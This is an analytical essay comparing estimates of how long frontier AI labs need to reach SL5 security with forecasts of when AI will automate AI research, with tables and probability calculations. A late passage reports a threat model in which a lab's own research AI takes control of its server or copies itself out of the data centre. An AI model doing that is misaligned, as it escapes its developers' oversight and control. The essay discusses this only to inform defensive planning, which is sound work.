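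Cost also affects how long the hardening takes. Ladish guessed that SL5 would consume about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said he had no well-calibrated estimate. Lahav and Nevo also thought the cost of reaching SL3, SL4 or SL5 still needed robust study. Ladish thought ordinary incentives might get companies to SL3 and some of them to SL4, but probably not to SL5, because a company that pays for SL5 falls behind its competitors. If he is right, any estimate of how long SL5 takes should be counted from whenever something changes those incentives.

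### Where the estimates come from

| Estimate | Starting point | End point | Main assumptions | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024: "e.g., five years" | When work on the advanced measures begins | The critical measures against the most capable attackers are developed and deployed | Labs may not do the work unless someone prompts them | Judgement in a report that drew on expert interviews |
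| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026: available by 2028/2029, then up to six months to activate | Task force founded in March 2025; preparations must start now | SL5 works at a lab that chooses to activate it | Labs complete the slow preparations before they need them | A goal, developed with labs and security specialists |
| Dean, 2025: about 12 months | WSL3 | WSL5, for weights only | A top-priority government effort | Judgement within a scenario, partly informed by workshop polls |

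In his talk, Ladish credited the five-year figure to RAND. It did not come from his work at Anthropic, which he had left two years earlier. He said that he did not know enough to judge whether the figure was right, and he invited the audience to prove it wrong. At the time, RAND had published only a short interim report, though Ladish had also spoken to its authors. A machine-written summary under the transcript repeats the figure but omits the attribution and his doubts.

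RAND wrote in its full report, from May 2024, that developing, implementing and deploying the measures needed against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". Ladish said some of the research and development alone could take as long as five years, which would leave deployment still to come. RAND's estimate is the one to use, with wide error bars. Five years of work would end in May 2029 if it had begun in earnest when the report came out, or in March 2030 if it had begun when the SL5 Task Force was founded. Neither date is reliable, because labs did not necessarily begin the slow work at either time.

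The SL5 Task Force's date is a target. In May 2025, Thiergart said the aim was to make it possible for American labs to deploy SL5 within three years, by about May 2028, and ideally sooner. The March 2026 draft gives 2028/2029, so the target may have slipped. The Institute for Security and Technology's page gives an activation time of three to six months, while the draft gives six.

The task force aims to give labs the option of switching on SL5 within six months of deciding to, but it leaves that decision to them. For example, a lab that has the buildings, chips and vetted staff ready in December 2028 should have SL5 working by June 2029 if it decides that month, or by July 2030 if it waits until January 2030 to decide.

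Most of the difficulty is in preparing a lab to finish the hardening in six months. The task force writes standards and builds prototypes, but the lab has to pay for the data centres and chips, years before it is sure it needs them. The 2028/2029 date means little for a lab that hasn't started. The six months would also have to cover moving staff, code and unfinished experiments onto an isolated network, which seems optimistic unless the lab has rehearsed the move. According to the institute's page, SL5 will probably come after AI systems reach the thresholds for automating AI research on the default path, so even the task force doesn't treat its target as the likely outcome.

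Dean's 12-month estimate comes from a scenario with much more urgency, in which China steals the leading American lab's best model in early 2027. The US government finds out within a month and makes the lab's security a top priority, partly because of the theft and partly because the models are becoming so useful. The lab starts the 12 months at WSL3, which Dean assumed it had reached in 2026. He allows for AI systems with superhuman hacking skills, which would help both attackers and defenders, and for larger weights that take longer to steal.

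Dean rated OpenAI and Anthropic at WSL2 in December 2024, and his scenario reaches WSL5 about three years later. That is much closer to the task force's timetable than the 12-month figure suggests. He expects secrets to take longer to secure than weights, with SSL5 reached only in 2028, after the lab has relocated researchers, isolated its networks and put superhuman AI systems in charge of much of its surveillance and security decisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such secrets are spread across code, messages and experiments as well as people's heads.

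Dean drew partly on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. He reports a consensus that AI companies would probably need government assistance to implement SL5, and "some consensus" that it would take top-priority government help and more than six months. His captions summarise these answers without giving percentages or the number of respondents. People who attend such workshops may also take the threat more seriously than other security professionals. The result on timing supports Dean's 12 months only weakly, because "more than six months" is just as compatible with RAND's five years.

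### Why the estimates differ

RAND's estimate includes time to invent and test products that did not exist in 2024, whereas Dean's one-year scenario leaves little time for new hardware. A lab probably could not finish in 12 months if it had to wait for new accelerators, because their security features take years to develop. Either chip makers would need to be far along in developing those features before the year began, or the lab would have to rely on existing chips, guards and isolation. AI systems could also speed up the engineering in Dean's scenario, but a lab that plans on this is relying on the technology it is trying to secure.

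Government help also explains some of the difference. A government can vet staff, share intelligence about attackers and test defences in ways that a company cannot match. Mitch and colleagues concluded that mandatory government standards have the greatest potential to defend labs against state attackers, while self-regulation would probably leave security uneven across the industry. Nevo has proposed a national programme of this kind in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The 12 months of work with a government would start only when the government commits, which in Dean's scenario happens only after a theft.

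The size of the task matters at least as much. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that could be built today from proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let information pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most important components.

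This differs from what RAND said in 2024 because the two reports describe different kinds of system. In 2024 RAND thought it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and it wanted more research before labs tried to serve customers at SL5. The newer design gives up most of that interaction. It runs an already trained model on fixed software, with limited connections and tight restrictions on who may enter. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The next step is detailed design and prototyping, so "can be implemented today" means that work could begin now, not that a lab could start using the facility next month.

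Such a site could hold a finished research model securely, but that would solve only part of the problem for a lab worried about automated research. AI research means changing code, running new experiments and training new models, and a facility with fixed software isn't designed for that. A lab could keep the model inside and run its experiments elsewhere, roughly as in the draft standard's weight enclaves, but those experiments would still produce algorithmic secrets and new weights that need protection.

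It therefore makes sense to plan for two dates, one for the first hardened site for running a model and one for a whole lab that trains models and does research at SL5. The first site could be ready well before 2028/2029 if a lab starts building now, though no published schedule confirms this. Securing a whole lab is a much larger job, and for that the task force's target looks ambitious and RAND's five years looks reasonable. Twelve months is best read as what a government might achieve in an emergency with a lab that is already well prepared.

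### What if SL5 is the wrong target?

All of these estimates assume that SL5 is necessary and achievable. RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, and disagreed mostly about details at SL3. For SL4 and SL5, they could not agree whether the SL3 measures might already be enough or whether no system could ever be secure enough.

If the SL3 measures are enough, hardening takes far less time, because labs don't have to wait for special chips or shielded buildings. A lab that was already close to SL3 in mid-2025 could have finished by now. But RAND's analysis suggests that SL3 is not enough against states. It lists eight methods of attack that are probably infeasible for criminals and insiders but probably feasible for states. SL3 is not designed to stop these methods, so a lab that relies on it to stop a state is assuming that the state won't use them. RAND also warns that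 the public record understates what states can do, because most of the advanced operations known to the national security experts it interviewed never became public.

If no system can ever be enough, there is no completion date to estimate, but the work could still be worthwhile. Ladish thinks that advanced states can break into almost any target but have to choose carefully, because each attempt is expensive and may expose a valuable method. Thiergart says that labs can make attacks much more expensive even if they start late. On this view, a lab should favour the measures that raise an attacker's costs soonest, without waiting for a complete SL5 system. Higher costs may not deter a state, however, because a model that can automate AI research may be worth almost any price to it.

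RAND takes a position between these extremes. Its experts agreed more about which measures belong on each list than about which contribute most to security, so a lab that is short of time can't tell which slow measures add little and could be left out.

RAND's experts disagreed about output limits, which cap how much data can leave a system with access to the weights. Some considered them extremely useful and said they would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm it. Because a lab would need to control only a small number of connections, output limits could protect its weights fairly well long before its new buildings and chips are ready, but only if the supporters are right.

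The experts did agree overwhelmingly on confidential computing. In mid-2024 RAND described it as feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production. In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues compared commercial chips with the stricter demands of SL5 and still found important gaps. A lab that plans to reach SL5 by 2028 needs chip makers to close those gaps in less time than has passed since RAND identified the technology as the next step, or it needs a way to work around the gaps.

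## Dating the arrival of AI research automation

To set a deadline for its security work, a lab also needs to estimate when AI systems will take over AI research. They already do part of it. Published forecasts for the rest range from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters disagree about the pace of progress and partly because they are predicting different milestones.

### What the labs have automated so far

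On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do clearly specified research work under a person's direction, including some tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system.

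OpenAI also published figures on its researchers' use of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per workday of human labour in the research organisation. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly cautions that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The figure also includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

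The success rates are more informative. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success generally became more common between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Such agents can save researchers a lot of time, but they can't run a project unsupervised. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which probably removed many open-ended ones.

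Later that month, Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, which rates the company's research tasks on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI "collaborates" at AL3, doing large parts of a task under close direction, and "leads" at AL4, completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

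Anthropic built the index from about 15,000 tasks in its internal records of July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Claude investigated how staff and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level.

Both companies measured themselves, and both used AI models for some of the grading. The jump from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. A task counts towards the 26% only when it reaches AL4, so if many tasks were just below that level in February, a modest improvement in Claude could have pushed them over it.

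Still, Anthropic had less evidence earlier in the year, because most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members when it judged that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of entry-level researchers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, points this out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

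### Whether AI progress has sped up

How much AI speeds up research matters more than how many tasks it automates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, but a lab can write far more code without improving its models faster. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster. It did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of that work, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

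METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic from the inside and published its findings on 5 November. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The score of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before that (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead.

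The 1.9 figure doesn't necessarily contradict what Anthropic wrote in August, because it covers the whole acceleration, whereas Anthropic was describing only the part that AI caused. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts that share into a speed-up from AI of about 1.7 times. So Anthropic could have been right that AI had not doubled its pace, even if AI had come close to doing so.

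Employees' estimates of their productivity are a poor guide to how fast a lab's research is progressing. Anthropic employees with access to its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would have been without AI. They may be overestimating, and even an accurate figure would measure research labour rather than progress.

METR's estimate also deserves some caution, because outsiders have to take its central judgement partly on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

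There are other possible explanations for the faster rise in scores. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out, because a lab can also spend more on staff, data and experiments.

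The evidence for an acceleration is also weaker without Anthropic's unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI blog, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Outsiders therefore can't check whether progress is accelerating, and would be late to notice a real acceleration.

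### Extrapolating the length of tasks

Most of the best-known forecasts begin with METR's "time horizon". METR has people do a set of tasks, mainly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which is called its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, because the model has to be more reliable. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, and it fails at many tasks that take people less time than that.

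For some years this horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can extrapolate to estimate when it will reach a length that seems to amount to automation. But to measure the horizon, METR needs tasks that the best models fail at. If a model completes almost every task in the set, METR can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. In May 2026, METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time.

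On 20 November METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The 16-hour ceiling therefore applies to the older set of tasks. But Kinniment and colleagues also warn in their full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure, and the lengths of the new tasks are partly estimates of how long people would need.

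The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, uses this trend to date the automated coder. It defines this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) lists the reasons, including two changed assumptions. Kokotajlo now thought that the horizon was doubling every 4 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 5.5, and that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year instead of the three he had previously required.

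A simple calculation shows how much each change matters. Naam puts the 80% horizon of the best model in early 2026 at 4 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 500 times as long, so reaching it takes about nine doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, the trend reaches one year in early 2029. If each takes 5.5 months, it gets there more than a year later. Requiring a three-year horizon adds about six months with 4-month doublings. Kokotajlo's model is more complicated, and a forecaster who expects the doublings to speed up will get an earlier date.

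By August the group was less satisfied with the method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. People also disagree strongly about whether horizon growth will speed up, and the answer can change the predicted date a great deal.

They now prefer to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they subtract 1 and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. For example, if AI now makes engineers three times as fast, the remainder is 2, and four doublings would raise it to 32, an uplift of 33. If each doubling took six months, that would take two years. Coding uplift is closer to the milestone than performance on test tasks is. But this method depends on measuring uplift, and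 self-reported figures can be far from the lab's overall pace, as the 12-fold productivity reported by Anthropic's staff shows.

### Comparing the forecasts

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision is March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has given odds for a more demanding milestone, a successor model that AI builds with no human involvement. The Decoder reported his odds in May 2026 in *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...*. He has also suggested, according to Verdict, that some models could be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years.

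Other forecasts concern the kind of work AI could do. In September 2026 the Brazilian magazine Exame reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers, who wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), using a definition that requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

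| Milestone | Date or probability | Forecaster | Condition or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 | OpenAI, September 2026 | A company target, with no probability attached |
| A successor built with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 | Jack Clark, May 2026 | Personal estimate |
| Automated coder | Median of mid-2028 for Kokotajlo, mid-2030 for Lifland | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Relies heavily on METR's time horizons |
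| Automated coder | Slightly earlier than in the previous forecasts | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Adds coding uplift and revenue as methods |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI automates research projects lasting months | By mid-2028 | More than 20 researchers, September 2026 | Some tentative extrapolations |
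| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it | Median of 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | If AGI arrives before 2100 |

The superhuman AI researcher comes later than the automated coder. Lifland and colleagues place it at roughly the point where a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than have the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds of reaching it before 2029. By November, all the forecasters thought it would probably come in 2027.

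They changed their minds mainly because of METR's investigation. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In February, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace. They later raised this to about 75%. The two comparisons use different measures, but a lab that had set its schedule in February would have had good reason to replace it in November.

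The November forecast is probably the least settled of the group's three. The forecasters published it quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they doubted any would undermine the main conclusions. It also relies on an estimate for one company, and most of the evidence for that estimate is secret. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50%, "but not so far under". He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development.

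People at the leading labs also think that automation may be near. In a statement published by Clark, chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI say that the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Their agreement is useful evidence because they can see internal models that outsiders can't, but it isn't an independent check because they are also the people most invested in the technology.

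### Reasons to expect a later date

The most direct evidence for slower progress comes from inside the labs. Naam used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upwards for vague or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure.

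Part of the gap was predictable. METR timed generally skilled programmers, and an expert who already knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. Its tasks also tend to have results a computer can check, while a researcher may give an agent an unclear request and dislike the answer.

If the gap stayed at 33-fold, or about five doublings, it would delay automation by only about 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If the gap keeps growing, a date extrapolated from METR's tests could be wrong by many years.

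But researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI reports that they are delegating more complex work. If tasks of a given length are also getting harder or vaguer, the success rate could stay flat while the agents improve. An unreliable agent can also speed up research if a person can quickly spot its failures and try again. Naam's figures are good evidence that agents still need a researcher, but weaker evidence that AI isn't speeding research up.

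In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, connects these weaknesses to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. That works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much harder to reward a good choice of research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. If models' judgement keeps lagging, the automated coder could arrive on schedule and the superhuman researcher much later.

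The work left to people can also limit how much research speeds up. If AI did half of a research project instantly and people did the other half at their old speed, the project would go only twice as fast. Automating 90% of it would allow a tenfold speed-up at most. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up more of its researchers' effort, and thinks computing power may become a tighter limit.

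For progress to keep accelerating, each improvement in AI has to make the next one come sooner. Suppose a better model raises research output by 20%. If the next improvement of the same size takes 10% more research, it arrives sooner. If it takes 40% more, because the easy ideas have run out, it arrives later, even though AI is doing more of the work. METR saw no sign of strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, but according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. That analysis is probably the most important thing outsiders can't check.

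The 2050 median is much weaker evidence for delay. AI could automate the research at an AI lab long before it outperformed top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so an expert could expect the first in 2028 and the second in 2050 without contradiction. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

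### Which milestone matters for security

Planning security around any of the dates in the table is risky, because a model can be worth stealing before it reaches these milestones. Humans still direct the research at Anthropic, but AI already seems to be speeding it up by well over half. A lab that stole the model and got the same speedup would make about 20 months of progress in a year.

The thief probably wouldn't get all of it without Anthropic's tools, working methods and chips. A competitor may also be able to rent something nearly as good. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has deployed externally that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Anyone with access to that model has less reason to steal an equally capable one, except to avoid the developer's safeguards.

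A thief's gain is therefore mostly the difference between a lab's best internal model and the best one that outsiders can use. That difference could be large even if the internal model can't replace every engineer or researcher and still needs a great deal of human help. It will tend to grow if labs keep their best research models to themselves.

This makes the automated coder a better planning milestone than the superhuman researcher, but only as the latest date for security to be ready. A lab can learn more by comparing how much its newest internal model speeds up its staff with how much models already on sale do. Anthropic's employees reported twice the productivity gain with its most capable internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These self-reports are unreliable, but they suggest the difference may already be substantial. METR traced the acceleration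 to unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, so the weights a thief would most want may already exist.

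## Comparing the two dates

Warnings about lab security often contrast slow security work with fast AI progress. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, writes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while leading AI models are advancing towards human-level ability on timelines of months. He may well be right to worry, but this contrast doesn't show whether labs will be secure before AI research is automated. To determine that, a lab has to estimate both dates and compare them. If its security work will take three more years, it will finish too late if automation is two years away, but in time if automation is four years away.

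### The gap in months

OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. By November their group thought a superhuman AI researcher, a later milestone than the automated coder, would probably arrive in 2027. The end of 2027 is therefore the latest date that fits their newest forecast.

The table shows how many months before or after each of these dates a whole lab would be working at SL5. Every date means the end of the month or half-year, so "mid-2028" is the end of June.

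| SL5 in operation | Automation at the end of 2027 | March 2028 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027: a 12-month emergency effort that starts from SL3 in January 2027 | Same time | 3 early | 6 early | 30 early |
| End of 2028: the SL5 Task Force's target, if the lab has already activated SL5 by then | 12 late | 9 late | 6 late | 18 early |
| Mid-2029: the same target, followed by six months of activation | 18 late | 15 late | 12 late | 12 early |
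| End of 2031: five years of work from December 2026 | 48 late | 45 late | 42 late | 18 late |

A lab that follows the task force's plan has at least a year to spare if automation comes in mid-2030. If automation comes on any of the earlier dates, the lab is six to 18 months late. The choice of automation forecast therefore matters more than the six months of activation.

Mid-2030 is also the weakest of the four dates, because Lifland had moved to a much earlier forecast by November. It is still worth planning for, since Naam's figures on real research tasks suggest that progress could be slower than the forecasters expect. But a lab that relies on mid-2030 is assuming that Lifland's newer forecast is too early.

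Only the emergency effort would finish before the 2028 dates, and only by a small margin. It requires a government to commit in January 2027 and the lab to be at SL3 by then. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below that level. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* says the report relied on two people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not verify it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, as saying they were "not even fully" at SL3.

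RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for that level and allows six to 12 months to put them in place. If a lab spent that long reaching SL3 and only then began the 12-month effort, it would reach SL5 between mid-2028 and the end of 2028. That is three to nine months after OpenAI's date of March 2028, rather than three months before it. A lab just below SL3 should need less time, and it could do some of the work in parallel, but a four-month delay is enough to miss OpenAI's date.

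The 12 months could also be too short. In a November 2024 poll that Dean used, 15 of 27 people at a security workshop disagreed that a whole frontier lab could reach SL5 in under six months, even if the US government made AI security its top defence priority with a budget above $100 billion. Six thought it could.

These dates mainly concern the weights. Dean expects protecting algorithmic secrets to take another three to six months, so the emergency effort would finish between March and June 2028. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that some measures to protect secrets from highly capable states might need years of preparation, so the delay could be much longer.

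The five-year estimate is probably too pessimistic for a lab that has already planned secure buildings or negotiated with chip makers. If the lab had completed two years of that work, it would finish at the end of 2029, six months before mid-2030 but 18 months after mid-2028.

### Replacing dates with probabilities

A lab doesn't know either date, so it should also estimate how likely automation is to come before security. Clark estimates a chance of about 30% that a successor model will be built with no human involvement by 2027, and about 60% by the end of 2028. On these estimates, a lab that reaches SL5 at the end of 2028 has about a 60% chance of being too late.

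The readiness date is uncertain too. If a lab is equally likely to be ready at the end of 2027 and at the end of 2028, the calculation is:

(0.5 × 30%) + (0.5 × 60%) = 45%

The same method works for any set of readiness dates. It multiplies the chance of each date by the chance that automation has already arrived by then, and adds the results.

The even split is only an illustration, but another of Dean's polls can serve as a rough substitute. In January 2025, ten participants gave a 41.5% chance that a data centre the size of OpenAI's Stargate project would meet SL5 before 2028. If the remaining 58.5% is assigned to the end of 2028, the probability of being late rises slightly, to about 48%.

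That is still generous to the labs. Ten people is a small sample, and with a year left, two of the leading labs have reportedly not got past SL3. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of being ready by the end of 2027, a 50% chance of being ready at the end of 2028 and a 40% chance of being ready later. Clark gave no odds beyond 2028, but the chance that automation has arrived by any later date can't be lower than his 60% for the end of 2028. The lab would then have at least a 57% chance of being late.

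These are one person's odds, and Clark works at a company that is trying to automate its research. Someone who thinks he is twice as confident as he should be can use 15% and 30%. With the even split, the probability that security is late would then be about 23%, which is still a large risk for something that a lab can't undo. Clark's milestone is also harder to reach than the automated coder, so the probability of being late would be higher for a lab that wants SL5 by the time it has an automated coder.

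### Are the two dates independent?

The calculation assumes that the two dates are independent, meaning that learning a lab had finished its security early would not change an observer's estimate of when automation will arrive. This assumption is almost certainly false, because the same AI progress affects both dates.

Whether a lab is ready at the end of 2027 or the end of 2028 changes the outcome only if automation comes during 2028. Clark's odds imply a 30% chance of that. They also imply a 30% chance that automation comes by the end of 2027, in which case the lab is too late either way, and a 40% chance that it comes after 2028, in which case the lab is in time either way.

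| If automation comes during 2028, chance that the lab was ready by the end of 2027 | Overall chance that security is late |
|---|---|
| 100% | 30% |
| 80%: AI progress mostly helps the lab to finish early | 36% |
| 50%: the dates are independent | 45% |
| 20%: AI progress mostly holds the lab back | 54% |
| 0% | 60% |

With these odds and these two readiness dates, dependence can move the chance that automation arrives first from 45% to anywhere between 30% and 60%. The chance can't fall below 30% because automation has a 30% chance of arriving before both readiness dates.

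Dependence between the two dates is much more harmful if AI progress determines when the security work starts. If a government waits for an automated coder before it begins a 12-month effort, security will be 12 months late whether the coder arrives in 2027 or 2035. Faster hardening would shorten that delay.

In reality, even a theft might not prompt the emergency effort that follows it in Dean's scenario. Dean's ten poll participants gave a 32.8% chance that the US government would intervene urgently to bring security up to SL5 within six months if it found out that China had stolen an AI with a perfect score on Cybench. Cybench is a set of hacking problems from professional competitions. Dean arrived at his 12 months partly by allowing for doubt about whether the government would intervene, so the figure is a guess about how a government would behave as well as about how long the engineering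 would take.

### How AI strengthens attackers

AI progress also strengthens the attacks that SL5 has to withstand. OpenAI has already rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every five months. At that rate, they would grow about 28-fold in two years, roughly the time left until the task force's target. An attack's success also depends on what the lab has left undefended, so a 28-fold increase in capability doesn't make an attack 28 times as likely to succeed. But defences designed for the attackers of 2026 will probably be too weak by the time a lab switches them on.

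The change may be largest for attackers below the top class. A top-priority state operation already has 1,000 experts, while a criminal group has perhaps ten. If AI does the work of another 90 experts, the group starts to resemble a routine state operation. SL3 might then stop fewer of the attackers it was meant for, and a lab would need SL4 or SL5 sooner.

AI progress could also weaken a lab's existing defence. In Dean's scenario, frontier models grow to 10 terabytes by April 2027, then shrink to 5 terabytes by December as automated research makes them more efficient. If a lab had capped its outgoing traffic so that the larger model would take two months to steal, the smaller one would take only one. To maintain the two-month delay, the lab would have to lower the cap every time its models shrank.

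Encryption is a more immediate example. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) described recent discoveries by frontier AI companies, together with possible advances in quantum computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the upgrades the NSA recommends are not always easy, cheap or quick. In a joint statement with two other US agencies, the NSA also said the advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

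The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies heavily on encryption. It puts two separate encryption devices on each link between sites, but these offer little protection if both use the same weakened method. Officials in the United States and elsewhere want to complete the move to quantum-resistant encryption by 2031, according to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*. A lab can probably upgrade its own network faster, but it would still be replacing part of its design while trying to finish the rest.

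The lab's own models may also become attackers. Participants in Dean's poll thought that an AI doing research in an SL4 data centre could take control of its server, or copy itself out, once it could handle hacking tasks that take a top team of five about a year. In Dean's scenario, the leading American lab's AI reaches that point around October 2027, while the lab is still working towards SL5. Neither the poll, which was tiny, nor the scenario's date is strong evidence. But an AI already inside the network avoids many of the obstacles that make theft hard for a foreign intelligence service.

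### What AI can do for the defence

Defenders have the same tools, and there is already good evidence that they work. In April 2026, Anthropic gave approved security partners access to its Mythos model. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Across about 50 partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

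Mythos also wrote working exploits on its own, so an attacker with a similar model could use many of the same discoveries. A lab has an advantage because it can search its own source code and fix a flaw before anyone attacks it. However, it has to fix nearly all the flaws that matter, because a thief may need only one.

Finding a flaw is also faster than fixing it. The IFP essay warns that attackers can use new tools immediately against existing weaknesses, while defenders often need evaluations, approvals and coordination before they can change a critical system. It notes that a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines. Even if AI finds every serious bug in a week, engineers may spend months checking that the fixes don't break anything.

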